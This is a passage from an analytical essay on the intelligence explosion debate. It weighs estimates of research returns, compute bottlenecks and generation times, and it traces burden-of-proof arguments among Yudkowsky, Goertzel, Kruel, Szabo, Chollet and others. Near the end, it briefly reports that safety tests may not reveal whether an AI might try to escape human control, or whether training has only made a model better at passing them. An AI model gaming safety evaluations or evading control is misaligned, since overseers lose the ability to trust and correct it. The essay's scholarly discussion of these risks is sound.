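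Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research institute Epoch AI are less confident. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they use numbers of published papers to estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. All three central estimates are above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is large and the range of estimates extends below it. Counting papers also misses ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision.

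Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They estimate yearly growth rates, compounded continuously, of about 1.3 for spending on computing, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. If computing counts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, total input grew at about 1.15, and r is about 0.95. Including academic research, where inputs probably grew more slowly, would raise r. The data are too poor to distinguish an r of 0.95 from an r of 1.05, though the two lead to opposite long-run outcomes.

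### Do AI researchers need more chips?

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If this limits progress, doubling their number won't double the research. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard formula in which research output is proportional to

researchers^(1/3) × computing^(2/3)

The exponents come from their estimate that laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of researchers then produces only 26% more research. This divides r by three and brings all their central estimates of r below 1. If researchers can substitute for computing even less than this, the explosion fails whatever the value of r.

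Eth and Davidson take the problem seriously but think there are plausible ways around it, because better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments need. If doubling software efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, the number of experiments keeps up with the number of researchers and the penalty disappears. But if the experiments that matter are the largest training runs the laboratory's chips allow, more efficient software makes each run produce a better model without making room for more runs.

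The dispute depends largely on whether discoveries from small experiments still work in large models. Ho and Whitfill propose to study this directly. They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Ho and Whitfill admit that testing ideas at the largest scale may take as much computing as training a leading model.

These models also leave out much of what people mean by an intelligence explosion, because they mostly describe AI researchers becoming more numerous, not smarter. Even unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would contribute little. Smarter researchers might get far more out of the same chips, but intelligence may also be much harder to increase than efficiency, so including it could raise or lower the estimate of r.

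### The time each generation takes

In Jones's model, a huge number of researchers would make enormous progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Ord's August 2026 paper shows how much this delay matters.

A program has to finish an improvement before it can use it to make the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. He proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

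- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in ability add up to infinity.

If the first generation takes a year, the next half a year, the next a quarter, and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. Even if each adds only one point of ability, the program passes every level before the two years end. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described such a series in 1985, in which computers do the research needed to double their own speed.

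Now suppose that every generation takes one year. Only two generations fit into two years, and two finite gains can't add up to infinity. The program can still improve very quickly. If its ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current ability, it rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year, but it never reaches infinity. The growth equation with k = 2 and c = 1 describes the same rule without the delay, and in that case ability reaches infinity after one year.

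An explosion also requires generation times to shrink quickly enough. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so any finite period contains only finitely many generations. About 12,000 fit into the first ten years. Gains that shrink too fast also prevent an explosion. If each gain is half the one before, ability stays below a fixed limit even after infinitely many generations.

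The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky uses as an illustration, shows how much delay matters in a chain reaction. In Chicago in December 1942, each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. With the same multiplication but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

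Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI's generation times can shrink towards zero. A program can rewrite the software around a language model in seconds, but improving a model's main training takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI takes over from people and the generation time falls. Once the generation time stops falling, growth would settle into a much faster exponential than before, and later level off.

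A program that only edits its own code needs no chip factory or training run, so its generations could be very short, which favors the short-program thesis. But Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else about the AI stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about four hours per round, but its language model stayed fixed. A Gödel machine could in principle change all of its own software, but each proof might take longer to find than the last, which would make its generations longer.

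Ord's conditions also concern the whole series of generations, so nobody can check them by measuring a few. Ability could reach infinity within two years if the generations took 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, but never if they took 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on. The first two generations take the same time in both series.

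## Who did each side say must prove its case?

Nobody can yet measure whether self-improvement would speed up or fade, so much of the dispute has been about which side has the burden of proof. That side must support its claim, and it loses by default if neither side produces enough evidence.

### Courts, laboratories and ordinary arguments

Lawyers have worked out the idea of a burden of proof in the most detail. A Roman legal maxim puts the burden on the person who asserts something, not on the person who denies it. Common-law courts divide it into a burden of production and a burden of persuasion. Suppose a woman sues a builder, claiming that his scaffolding fell on her car. To meet the burden of production, she must offer enough evidence to make the case worth answering. Once she has shown photographs of a pole lying across the car, the builder will probably lose unless he offers some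 evidence of his own. The burden of persuasion stays with her throughout, so the builder wins if the judge thinks the two stories are equally likely.

Courts also set a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence has to be. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than false, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Scientists usually put the burden on whoever claims to have found something new. Particle physicists don't announce a discovery unless chance alone would produce such a strong signal only about once in 3.5 million tries. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy recorded neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Although the result passed this test, most physicists still suspected a mistake, and the team later traced the result largely to a loose fibre-optic cable. Scientists can also leave a question open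 for decades, unlike a judge, who has to give a verdict.

Ordinary arguments have no judge to assign the burden of proof. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote several books on argumentation, held that the burden depends on the kind of conversation. If people are trying to persuade each other, each must defend their own claims, and someone who only doubts has nothing to defend. If they are deciding what to do, anyone who proposes an action must give reasons for it. Walton thought that arguments often go wrong when people switch from one kind of conversation to another without noticing.

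By this account, anyone who claims that an intelligence explosion will or won't happen must prove that claim, but someone who is simply unconvinced doesn't have to prove anything.

### Believing and acting

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until it has shown regulators that the drug is safe and effective. For dietary supplements, the law has worked roughly the other way round since 1994, and the government has to prove that a supplement is unsafe to get it off the market. A company might therefore be allowed to sell one pill but not another, even if scientists had the same evidence about both and people should believe the same things about them.

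How much evidence an action needs depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English judge, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. With a fire alarm, failing to act is the worse mistake. If staying in a burning building is 999 times as bad as leaving for no reason, people should leave whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 in 1,000, even if they correctly believe there is almost certainly no fire.

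A person may have good reason to want precautions even if they think a hard takeoff is unlikely. Even someone who thinks one is likely may have no reason to give money to SIAI if the money would make no difference.

### Possible or likely?

In 2010 Ben Goertzel was working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle roughly the full range of tasks people can. SIAI had helped fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research there and was still one of its advisers. When he wrote about OpenCog on his blog, SIAI's supporters left many comments saying they hoped the project would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure of an AGI's safety amounted to committing the Holocaust.

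Goertzel answered in an October 2010 essay, which IEET also carried. He called the view behind these comments SIAI's "Scary Idea". According to this idea, anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race by accident. He had looked for a clear argument for it and found none, so he assembled one himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
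- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift into values with little respect for people.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level.
- A hard takeoff is highly likely to end badly unless it starts from a provably friendly design.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the others. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds with any confidence. He wrote that pointing out that something scary is possible "is a very different thing from having ...".

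Goertzel was right that four premises that might be true don't make a conclusion probable. But the people commenting on his essay wanted him to stop doing something, and they didn't need to show that disaster was likely to justify that. A commenter under *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, Kruel's reply to the essay, argued that good engineers assume the worst and design for it, so it is enough that an unproven AGI might destroy humanity. The commenter calculated that even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone is morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people. Somebody answered that if the machine also had a 0.2% chance of saving everyone, the same arithmetic would make it a crime not to start it. Another reply was that this doesn't follow if more work could first improve the odds.

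Goertzel also thought that people would die if AGI were delayed. Advanced AGI could help to cure diseases, so people who avoid building it because of speculative fears are, he half-joked, "killing my grandma". He wanted to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, study how they behaved, and let humanity decide what to do next once it knew far more. Engineers usually deal with uncertainty this way, but it is safe only if the early systems don't rapidly become much more intelligent before anyone has learned from them. Goertzel knew that SIAI's supporters would object on this point. He expected the path to a dangerous level of intelligence to be fairly gradual, but the essay presented this as his own judgement and gave little evidence for it.

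He also doubted that anyone could ever prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which later physicists may revise, and on a precise definition of safety, which he thought people might never manage to write. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. If he was right, requiring proof in advance would in effect ban AGI permanently, even if AGI would be safe.

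### A demand for a calculation

Kruel put Goertzel's line about possibility at the top of his post. He asked SIAI to set out "concisely and mathematically" how it had decided to make friendly AI its top priority. He wanted its probabilities, the reasoning behind each, and a comparison with other dangers to humanity. He also wanted SIAI to weigh the possible harm from slowing AI research and to account for the disagreement of most AI scientists. He cited as one model the case the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok had made for the importance of deflecting asteroids.

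Kruel made this demand while agreeing that an organisation like SIAI was necessary and deserved support. He wanted a formula with variables, so that outsiders could put in their own values and see what followed. He told commenters that he wasn't asking for probabilities that would survive peer review.

Yudkowsky had answered an earlier list of Kruel's doubts. Kruel had written that it seemed unreasonable to put all his eggs in one basket when he couldn't judge SIAI's claims. Yudkowsky replied that "suspending judgment is not a realistic policy." He said Kruel should let his uncertainty lower the probability he gave those claims, then donate wherever a dollar would do the most good. He referred Kruel to the debate with Hanson and told him to imagine a future in which AIs go foom and one in which they don't, and to ask which made more sense. He also asked whether Kruel had "better data from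 somewhere else."

That reply is good when the question is what to do, because keeping your money is also a decision, but weaker when the question is what to believe. Kruel imagined somebody claiming that a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world. He would want evidence and the opinion of independent experts, and "do you have better data than me?" would not satisfy him. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can test such a claim by experiment, so people have to rely partly on careful reasoning from known physics, but conceded that asking for outside experts was reasonable. Yudkowsky said such experts were lacking because scientists earn no prestige by working through very long arguments from an obscure group.

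Yudkowsky also tried to shift the burden of proof. He said that most predictions of this sort are "antipredictions", LessWrong's word for claims that sound bold but mostly express ignorance. For example, someone who has no idea whether a process will take nanoseconds or centuries should doubt that it will take between one and three years. On this view, anyone who expects AI to improve at a comfortable human pace is making the narrow prediction and has to defend it. Kruel answered that if an antiprediction contains no more information than the prediction it opposes, it can weaken that prediction but can't support SIAI's own estimate of the risk.

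The arithmetic supports Kruel. Suppose someone knows nothing about how long an AI would take to get from human level to far beyond it, and treats every tenfold range of times as equally likely. If the possible times run from an hour to a century, the probability of a takeoff within six months is about 61%. If they run from a month to a thousand years, it is about 19%. Because the result depends on the range, somebody still has to give reasons for choosing one range over another.

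A commenter told Kruel that he would never get what he wanted, because there would be no data to calculate with until the danger had either destroyed humanity or passed. The commenter said SIAI could offer only order-of-magnitude guesses, which its opponents could easily attack. Some LessWrong readers in Southern California had nevertheless started on a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back through its possible causes. Readers would be able to enter their own probabilities.

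In the discussion, Goertzel predicted that a formal argument would leave too wide a range of probabilities for anyone to say confidently that building AGI without a safety proof would almost certainly end badly, or that it almost certainly would not. He thought the exercise would therefore support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency, and would "reaffirm common sense".

He was probably right about the width of the range, but a wide range is not a reason to go ahead. If the chance of disaster could be anything from 1% to 90%, most people would want to stop and find out more. One commenter suggested a question closer to the decision Goertzel faced. If his design turned out, to nearly everyone's surprise, to be very close to working, would going ahead with it make a good long-term outcome for the world more or less likely?

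### Who has to pay?

Szabo also stated his view on the burden of proof in a reply. A commenter on his 2011 essay "The Singularity" had argued that an unfriendly AI could be so bad that even people who think it very improbable should worry about it. Szabo answered that inventing a half-plausible catastrophe "does not put the burden of proof on the skeptics to debunk them", or oblige anyone to pay for protection. He argued that people can make up endless disasters that the laws of physics don't exclude. Preventing them all would take infinite money, and their average probability is practically zero. By this reasoning, the people asking for money have to show why they need it.

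As a rule about spending, this is hard to dispute, although the commenter had already pointed out that SIAI was not spending Szabo's money. Its donors were the ones entitled to an explanation. But Szabo went further in the same reply, saying that before anyone takes the "catastrophists" seriously, they must show why his argument that specialised software outcompetes general AI doesn't apply. He was no longer only expressing doubt but making a claim about the future of the economy, so he also had a burden of proof.

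In 2012, Szabo returned to the subject with a post about what he called "Pascal's scams". SIAI's defenders replied in *[LINK] Nick Szabo* that he had misrepresented SIAI. They said its staff had rejected the argument that people should donate because of a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and had called the risk quite probable. A critic objected that Yudkowsky had refused to name either a probability or a date, which brought the discussion back to Kruel's demand.

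Other critics in the thread pointed out that even a high probability would not be enough to justify a donation. One suggested estimating the odds of hostile AI if SIAI had little money and again if it had plenty, since the value of a donation depends on the difference. If the odds are 30% in both cases, the danger is serious but the donation does nothing to reduce it. A defender answered that SIAI seemed to be the only group trying, and that more capable organisations might take over the work once the message spread. On this view, SIAI could be worth funding for the attention it attracted, even if it never solved the problem itself.

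### How much evidence is enough?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad sets a high standard of proof for claims of an intelligence explosion. Riley Harris, who summarised the paper for the EA Forum, wrote that "such extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Thorstad concludes that, until stronger evidence appears, people should think it unlikely that AI will leap far beyond human intelligence within months or years.

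The astronomer Carl Sagan made the slogan famous, and probability theory supports it. Suppose you give a hypothesis a 1 in 1,000 chance, then see evidence that is 100 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The chance rises only to about 9%. If you had started at 1 in 5, it would rise to about 96%. People who agree completely about the evidence can therefore reach very different conclusions because they disagree about how likely the claim was to begin with.

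That disagreement came up in the comments on Harris's summary. One commenter argued that standard economic models predict accelerating growth once AI can do most jobs, and that accelerating growth has been normal for most of human history. A defender of the paper called the historical claim "deeply misleading". The defender said that economies have moved from slower to faster phases of growth, but that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential, meaning its rate is constant. Another commenter said that a series of ever faster phases sounded like acceleration.

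They were also defending different claims. One participant used "singularity" to mean that the economy would grow more than tenfold in a decade. That requires growth of more than about 26% a year, which is extremely fast but much less startling than a machine as far above people as people are above mice. Bolder claims need more evidence, so critics can make the burden of proof look heavier by choosing the boldest version, and proponents can do the reverse with the mildest.

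A commenter asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, "short of us stumbling into the situation under discussion". This is a good question, because a standard that only the event itself can meet is useless for preparing for it. One possible answer is the experiments that Ho and Whitfill proposed. They could show that AI researchers need few extra chips, which would be evidence for rapid growth well before any explosion. Thorstad's defender also said that the paper treats diminishing returns as only one of several reasons for doubt. A good enough argument on the other side could outweigh them.

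Harris adds that doubt about the singularity hypothesis might naturally lead people to doubt that AI threatens human survival, if their worry depends on that hypothesis. To justify acting on that doubt, they would have to show that the hypothesis is unlikely enough to ignore, not just that it is unlikely.

### The onus on whoever takes the risk

Commenters on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* applied a different rule to proponents in 2009. One commenter, asciilifeform, wanted AGI as soon as possible. He expected civilisation to decline as cheap oil ran out, and preferred risking an AI disaster to slow stagnation. Somebody compared him to an acquaintance who defended reckless driving by saying that life is all about taking risks, but added that the driver mostly risked his own life, while asciilifeform was risking everyone's. Another reader told him that "the onus is on you" to show that the risks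 were worth taking.

Most people accept this rule in daily life. A factory owner who wants to store explosives next to a school has to satisfy the neighbours, who don't have to prove that the explosives will go off. But without some limit, the rule would require a baker to prove that a cake won't destroy the world. The lawyers' two burdens suggest that whoever raises the alarm should first produce enough evidence to make the danger worth answering, and whoever creates the danger should then show that it is acceptable. How much evidence is enough is a matter of judgement. One commenter in the thread thought that a threat to all humanity deserves a "hey, is anyone looking into this?" at a probability of 1 in 10,000.

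The plan to rebuild EURISKO shows how the two burdens of proof can fall on different people at once. Asciilifeform suspected that the program was a "mechanical Turk", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside, because nobody but Lenat had seen the code. Yudkowsky accepted Lenat's account and thought such programs led towards disaster. The burden of showing that EURISKO had really worked lay with those who said it had, so asciilifeform was entitled to ask them for evidence. But he also sided with the people who wanted to build and run something like it, and they bore the burden of proof on whether to do so. He could consistently ask for evidence about EURISKO's past results and still owe a case for rebuilding it.

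The risk of rebuilding EURISKO from Lenat's papers also depends on whether the original was real. If it was a fake, the project would be safe but would probably produce little, whereas a real EURISKO would make the project more useful and more dangerous. A builder therefore can't argue that the project is valuable because EURISKO worked and safe because it didn't. Recovering the source code has since answered part of asciilifeform's question. Running the old program has caused no known harm, though Yudkowsky had said only that EURISKO was a first step on a dangerous path, not that it was dangerous in itself.

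Besides refusing the burden of proof, Asciilifeform offered to accept blame for an AI catastrophe if his opponents would accept blame for an asteroid that a superintelligence could have deflected, and he accused them of favouring the status quo. He was right that holding back can also lead to deaths. But anyone who argues this must give some reason to expect the other disaster soon enough for the delay to matter, and commenters did not think he had given one.

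rwallace tried to give one. He feared that worries about AI would drive talented people away from ambitious software, and that humanity would miss its last chance to develop the technology it needed to survive. A commenter broke this down into six claims that all had to be true, guessed a probability for each, and multiplied them:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 1 in 50,000

Kruel later wanted this kind of calculation from SIAI, but here a proponent presented it to a critic. It also suggests why Goertzel expected so little from such exercises. The smallest number, 0.01, is the chance that fear of unfriendly AI would put off the people whose work was crucial. If the commenter had guessed 0.1, the result would have been 1 in 5,000, so whether rwallace's fear passes the 1-in-10,000 test depends on that one guess.

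The rule about risk-takers has another weakness when applied to the short-program thesis, because it requires an identifiable risk-taker. People could ask Goertzel to justify his project, but nobody can ask an unknown programmer in a basement to justify a program they haven't thought of yet. A government could guard against that person only by restricting things that millions of people use, such as ordinary computers or published algorithms, and whoever proposed those restrictions would have to justify them.

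### From a small charity to the big laboratories

In 2010 critics were asking a small charity to justify its requests for money, but today demands for justification are mostly directed at the people who run AI companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of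 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The Statement applies the 2009 rule to a whole industry. A person can sign it without believing that an intelligence explosion is likely, because it covers only what developers must show before they go ahead. Many people seem to agree with it. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64% of people thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI at least until it is proven safe.

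It is unclear how developers could meet this standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report results on safety tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at passing the tests. Companies also don't make precise, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Until better methods exist, the Statement would work as an indefinite ban, much as Goertzel feared a demand for proof would. Its supporters may be content with that, since they want development to wait for the science.

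Some of the people taking the risk now say openly that it is large. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Such statements make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger. But a researcher's personal estimate is not the explicit calculation that Kruel asked for, and it concerns large laboratories, so it is weak evidence about a short program.

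Company leaders and officials have accepted part of the burden, at least in words. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each increase in ability. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that AI laboratories must own their risks.

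The burden of proof for belief has shifted less. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't think it will. They see a "formidable argumentative burden" on strong transformationalists, who say the change is inevitable. Weak transformationalists, who call it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible, have less to prove.

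Their history also gives a reason to be careful with expert opinion, which Kruel had wanted as an independent check. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based his estimate of when AI would reach human level on surveys of experts. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, so many may already have shared the assumptions in question.

Skeptics who make forecasts have to defend them too. Like Szabo, Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of the Singularity, believes that growth of this kind always flattens into an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92%. Fisher and Severini argue that the S-curve deserves the same scrutiny as the exponential curves it is meant to replace. Only skeptics who make no long-term predictions avoid this burden, and they can't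 claim that an explosion won't happen.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that superintelligence will remove every obstacle in society. They expect people and institutions to set the pace of change. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. But all three take AI that automates AI research seriously, and they have begun testing the other side's case themselves rather than waiting for the other side to prove it. They give AI agents open-ended research projects and have experts review the resulting papers. The reviewers clearly rejected the first papers, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

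## What follows from "you can't prove it's impossible"?

Critics and proponents of the idea of an intelligence explosion have both argued from what the other side can't prove. Commenting on the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's blog post *No nonsense* (2013), a reader called Emil objected that "it has not even been demonstrated" that an explosion is physically possible. He compared belief in it to belief in the Loch Ness monster.

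Yudkowsky made the opposite kind of remark in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had passed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself, and he saw no strong reason why a general AI couldn't do the same with reasoning and science. He wrote that nobody had answered this point as far as he knew, and that it "certainly isn't settled by any theorem of computer science known to me".

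Both men were right about what nobody had proved. But Häggström told Emil that it is "a huge jump" from saying something has not been established to saying there is no reason to take it seriously. The jump from "no theorem forbids it" to "it will probably happen" is just as big, since no theorem forbids one person from winning the lottery every week for a year. Yudkowsky didn't make that second jump, because he was answering an essay that called an explosion impossible, and pointing out that no theorem forbids one is a fair reply to that claim.

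In another post, *Should We Ban Physics?*, he considers a rule against anything that could possibly cause a disaster. Physicists who calculate that a new experiment is safe might have made a mistake, so the rule would stop them from trying anything new.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

Someone who argues from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. John Locke, who named the argument in 1690, meant the slightly different tactic of telling an opponent to accept a proof or produce a better one. Yudkowsky came close to Locke's version when he asked Kruel whether he had better data.

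Some arguments from ignorance are good, though textbooks usually list the form as a fallacy. If a timetable shows no train at 3 a.m., there is almost certainly no train. In the 2000s the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford used probability theory to explain why some of these arguments are better than others. In one of their examples, finding no toxic effects is a good reason to think a drug safe after fifty tests, but a poor one after a single test. Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there only to the extent that the search would have found it if it were.

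A lack of evidence means nothing if nobody has looked for any. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that when the new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, doctors found no studies of whether it could spread between people, because none had been done yet. They told the public there was no evidence that it could.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion is possible. Then out of 1,000 worlds that look like ours as far as you can tell, an explosion is possible in 100, and some obstacle rules it out in the other 900. Researchers in every world look for an obstacle. If they find it 30% of the time when there is one, they find one in 270 worlds. That leaves 630 worlds with a hidden obstacle and 100 with none, so when a search finds nothing, the chance that an explosion is possible rises to 100/730, or about 14%. If they find it 95%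 of the time, only 45 worlds still have a hidden obstacle, and the chance rises to 100/145, or about 69%.

The general formula, if searches never report an obstacle that isn't there, is

P(possible, given that nobody found an obstacle) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

where p is the starting probability and s is the chance that a search would expose a real obstacle.

The critics' argument works the same way. Suppose that if an explosion were possible, there would be a 30% chance that somebody had demonstrated it by now. Then the lack of a demonstration removes 30 of the original 100 worlds in which an explosion is possible, and the chance falls from 10% to 70/970, or about 7%. If you also count the failure to prove an explosion impossible, 70 worlds remain in which it is possible and 630 in which it isn't, which brings the chance back to exactly 10%. So the two sides' failures to prove their claims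 can cancel out completely.

How much the lack of a disproof tells us therefore depends on how good the searches have been. Logicians have examined designs such as the Gödel machine closely enough that they would probably have noticed a contradiction, so the lack of one is good evidence that the idea is at least consistent. They have had much less chance of finding a proof that no program practical to run could set off an explosion, because lower bounds are weak even for simple tasks and nobody has stated this claim exactly. For that claim, s is probably close to zero, so the lack of a disproof hardly raises the probability that such a program exists.

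The search for a working program hasn't been thorough either. Few people have tried to write one, and they could easily have missed a short program that is hard to discover. But people have built plenty of programs that modify themselves, and none has set off an intelligence explosion, which is real evidence against the idea that almost any self-modifying program might.

### Chollet's case for impossibility

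François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, went further than asking for proof. His 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" argued that such an explosion can't happen, and Yudkowsky replied to it almost passage by passage.

Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being a human. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says little about a world as regular as ours. Yudkowsky illustrated this with three ways to predict coin tosses. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does well only with a coin that is biased to that degree. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

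(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of heads, and after 150 heads and 75 tails its estimate is about 67%. If the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, a person can notice the pattern and predict each flip, while Laplace's rule would only settle near a one-third chance of heads. Each method works on more kinds of coin than the one before, so we can call one intelligence more general than another. Human intelligence is general enough that people have walked on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for.

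The example doesn't show how general a real program could become. Yudkowsky ranked Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, above people, but no ordinary computer can run it.

Chollet also argued that a mind can't develop apart from a body, an environment and a culture. As evidence, he said that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. Yudkowsky answered that no major technical writer in the field thinks a mind can solve problems independently of its surroundings. He added that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot, and that an AI might need three days of it where a person needs three decades.

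This defends AI in general better than it defends the short-program thesis. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go, but Yudkowsky suggested that a general AI might learn from online papers and databases, and the thesis allows very little learning from such sources.

Chollet also argued that if the brain determined what a person could achieve, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. All human brains have much the same design, so the differences between people are little evidence of how far intelligence can go. People have built rockets, which even the smartest chimpanzee can't do. He proposed checking whether any such argument would also have shown that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, because if so,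 something is wrong with it.

Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is more serious. He pointed out that feedback loops are common. A larger army can conquer more territory, which supports a larger army, but empires don't grow without limit because other parts of the system hold them back. He thought science was another such loop and that its progress was roughly linear, since physicists had not achieved more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

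Yudkowsky objected that world economic output has grown exponentially, but he broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science and blamed bureaucracy. In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but thought science was accelerating, because scientists use their discoveries to build better tools. Discoveries have no agreed unit, so it is hard to say who is right. If progress has been linear while the number of scientists has grown enormously, that is evidence of the diminishing returns Thorstad describes, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI could supply the scientists.

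Progress can also be very fast despite bottlenecks. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, their field might move only 50 times faster because they would still have to wait for computers. Bottlenecks would then cancel 95% of the gain, but a year's progress would take only about a week.

Chollet has since put his view more moderately. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says that recursive self-improvement is real but typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. That is much easier to defend than the claim that an explosion is impossible. He may not object to the program being short. According to Summify, which publishes automatic summaries of interviews, he has suggested that human-level AI might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code. But the code would work on a large knowledge base, so it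 would not be the program that the short-program thesis describes.

Yudkowsky said at the start of his reply to Chollet that he wasn't trying to make the whole case for an explosion, and that a bad argument for impossibility would be bad even if an explosion were impossible. Someone persuaded first by Chollet's essay and then by the reply should return to roughly their original probability of an explosion. They should go slightly higher only if they think Chollet would probably have found a real obstacle if there were one.

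### Greg Egan's notebook

The Australian science fiction writer Greg Egan doubts that any mind could be as far above people as people are above other animals. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he compared minds to computers. His 1988 Amiga could do any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, if he was willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that people crossed a similar threshold when they mastered abstract reasoning. Billion-year-old aliens might think faster and know more, but "given enough patience, and a very large notebook," people could understand whatever the aliens had to tell them.

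Readers objected that people don't have unlimited patience. One pointed out that the chess program Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware, so two machines can be equal in Egan's sense and still perform very differently. Another thought that understanding a complicated relationship requires holding many parts of it in mind at once, and that a notebook might not make this possible.

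Even if Egan is right about understanding, his argument rules out only one kind of superiority, since he accepted that other minds could be faster. If a machine thought a million times as fast as a person, the person would need about 2,700 years to work through one day of its reasoning.

In a later online comment, Egan said that Yudkowsky was free to live by his own hunches, but nobody else had to take his probabilities seriously just because they hadn't been rigorously disproved. Like Szabo's similar reply, this is a reasonable answer to anyone who asks for money. But Egan had also called the scenarios immensely unlikely, and he would need to support that claim.

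### Is it a scientific question?

David Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala, thought there was too little evidence to discuss the probability of an intelligence explosion at all. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (Sumpter, 2013), he imagined someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees one of the first chariots. She predicts vehicles without horses, then flying machines, then bombs that destroy cities. Her neighbours tell her to get on with the harvest, and she builds a four-wheeled wagon.

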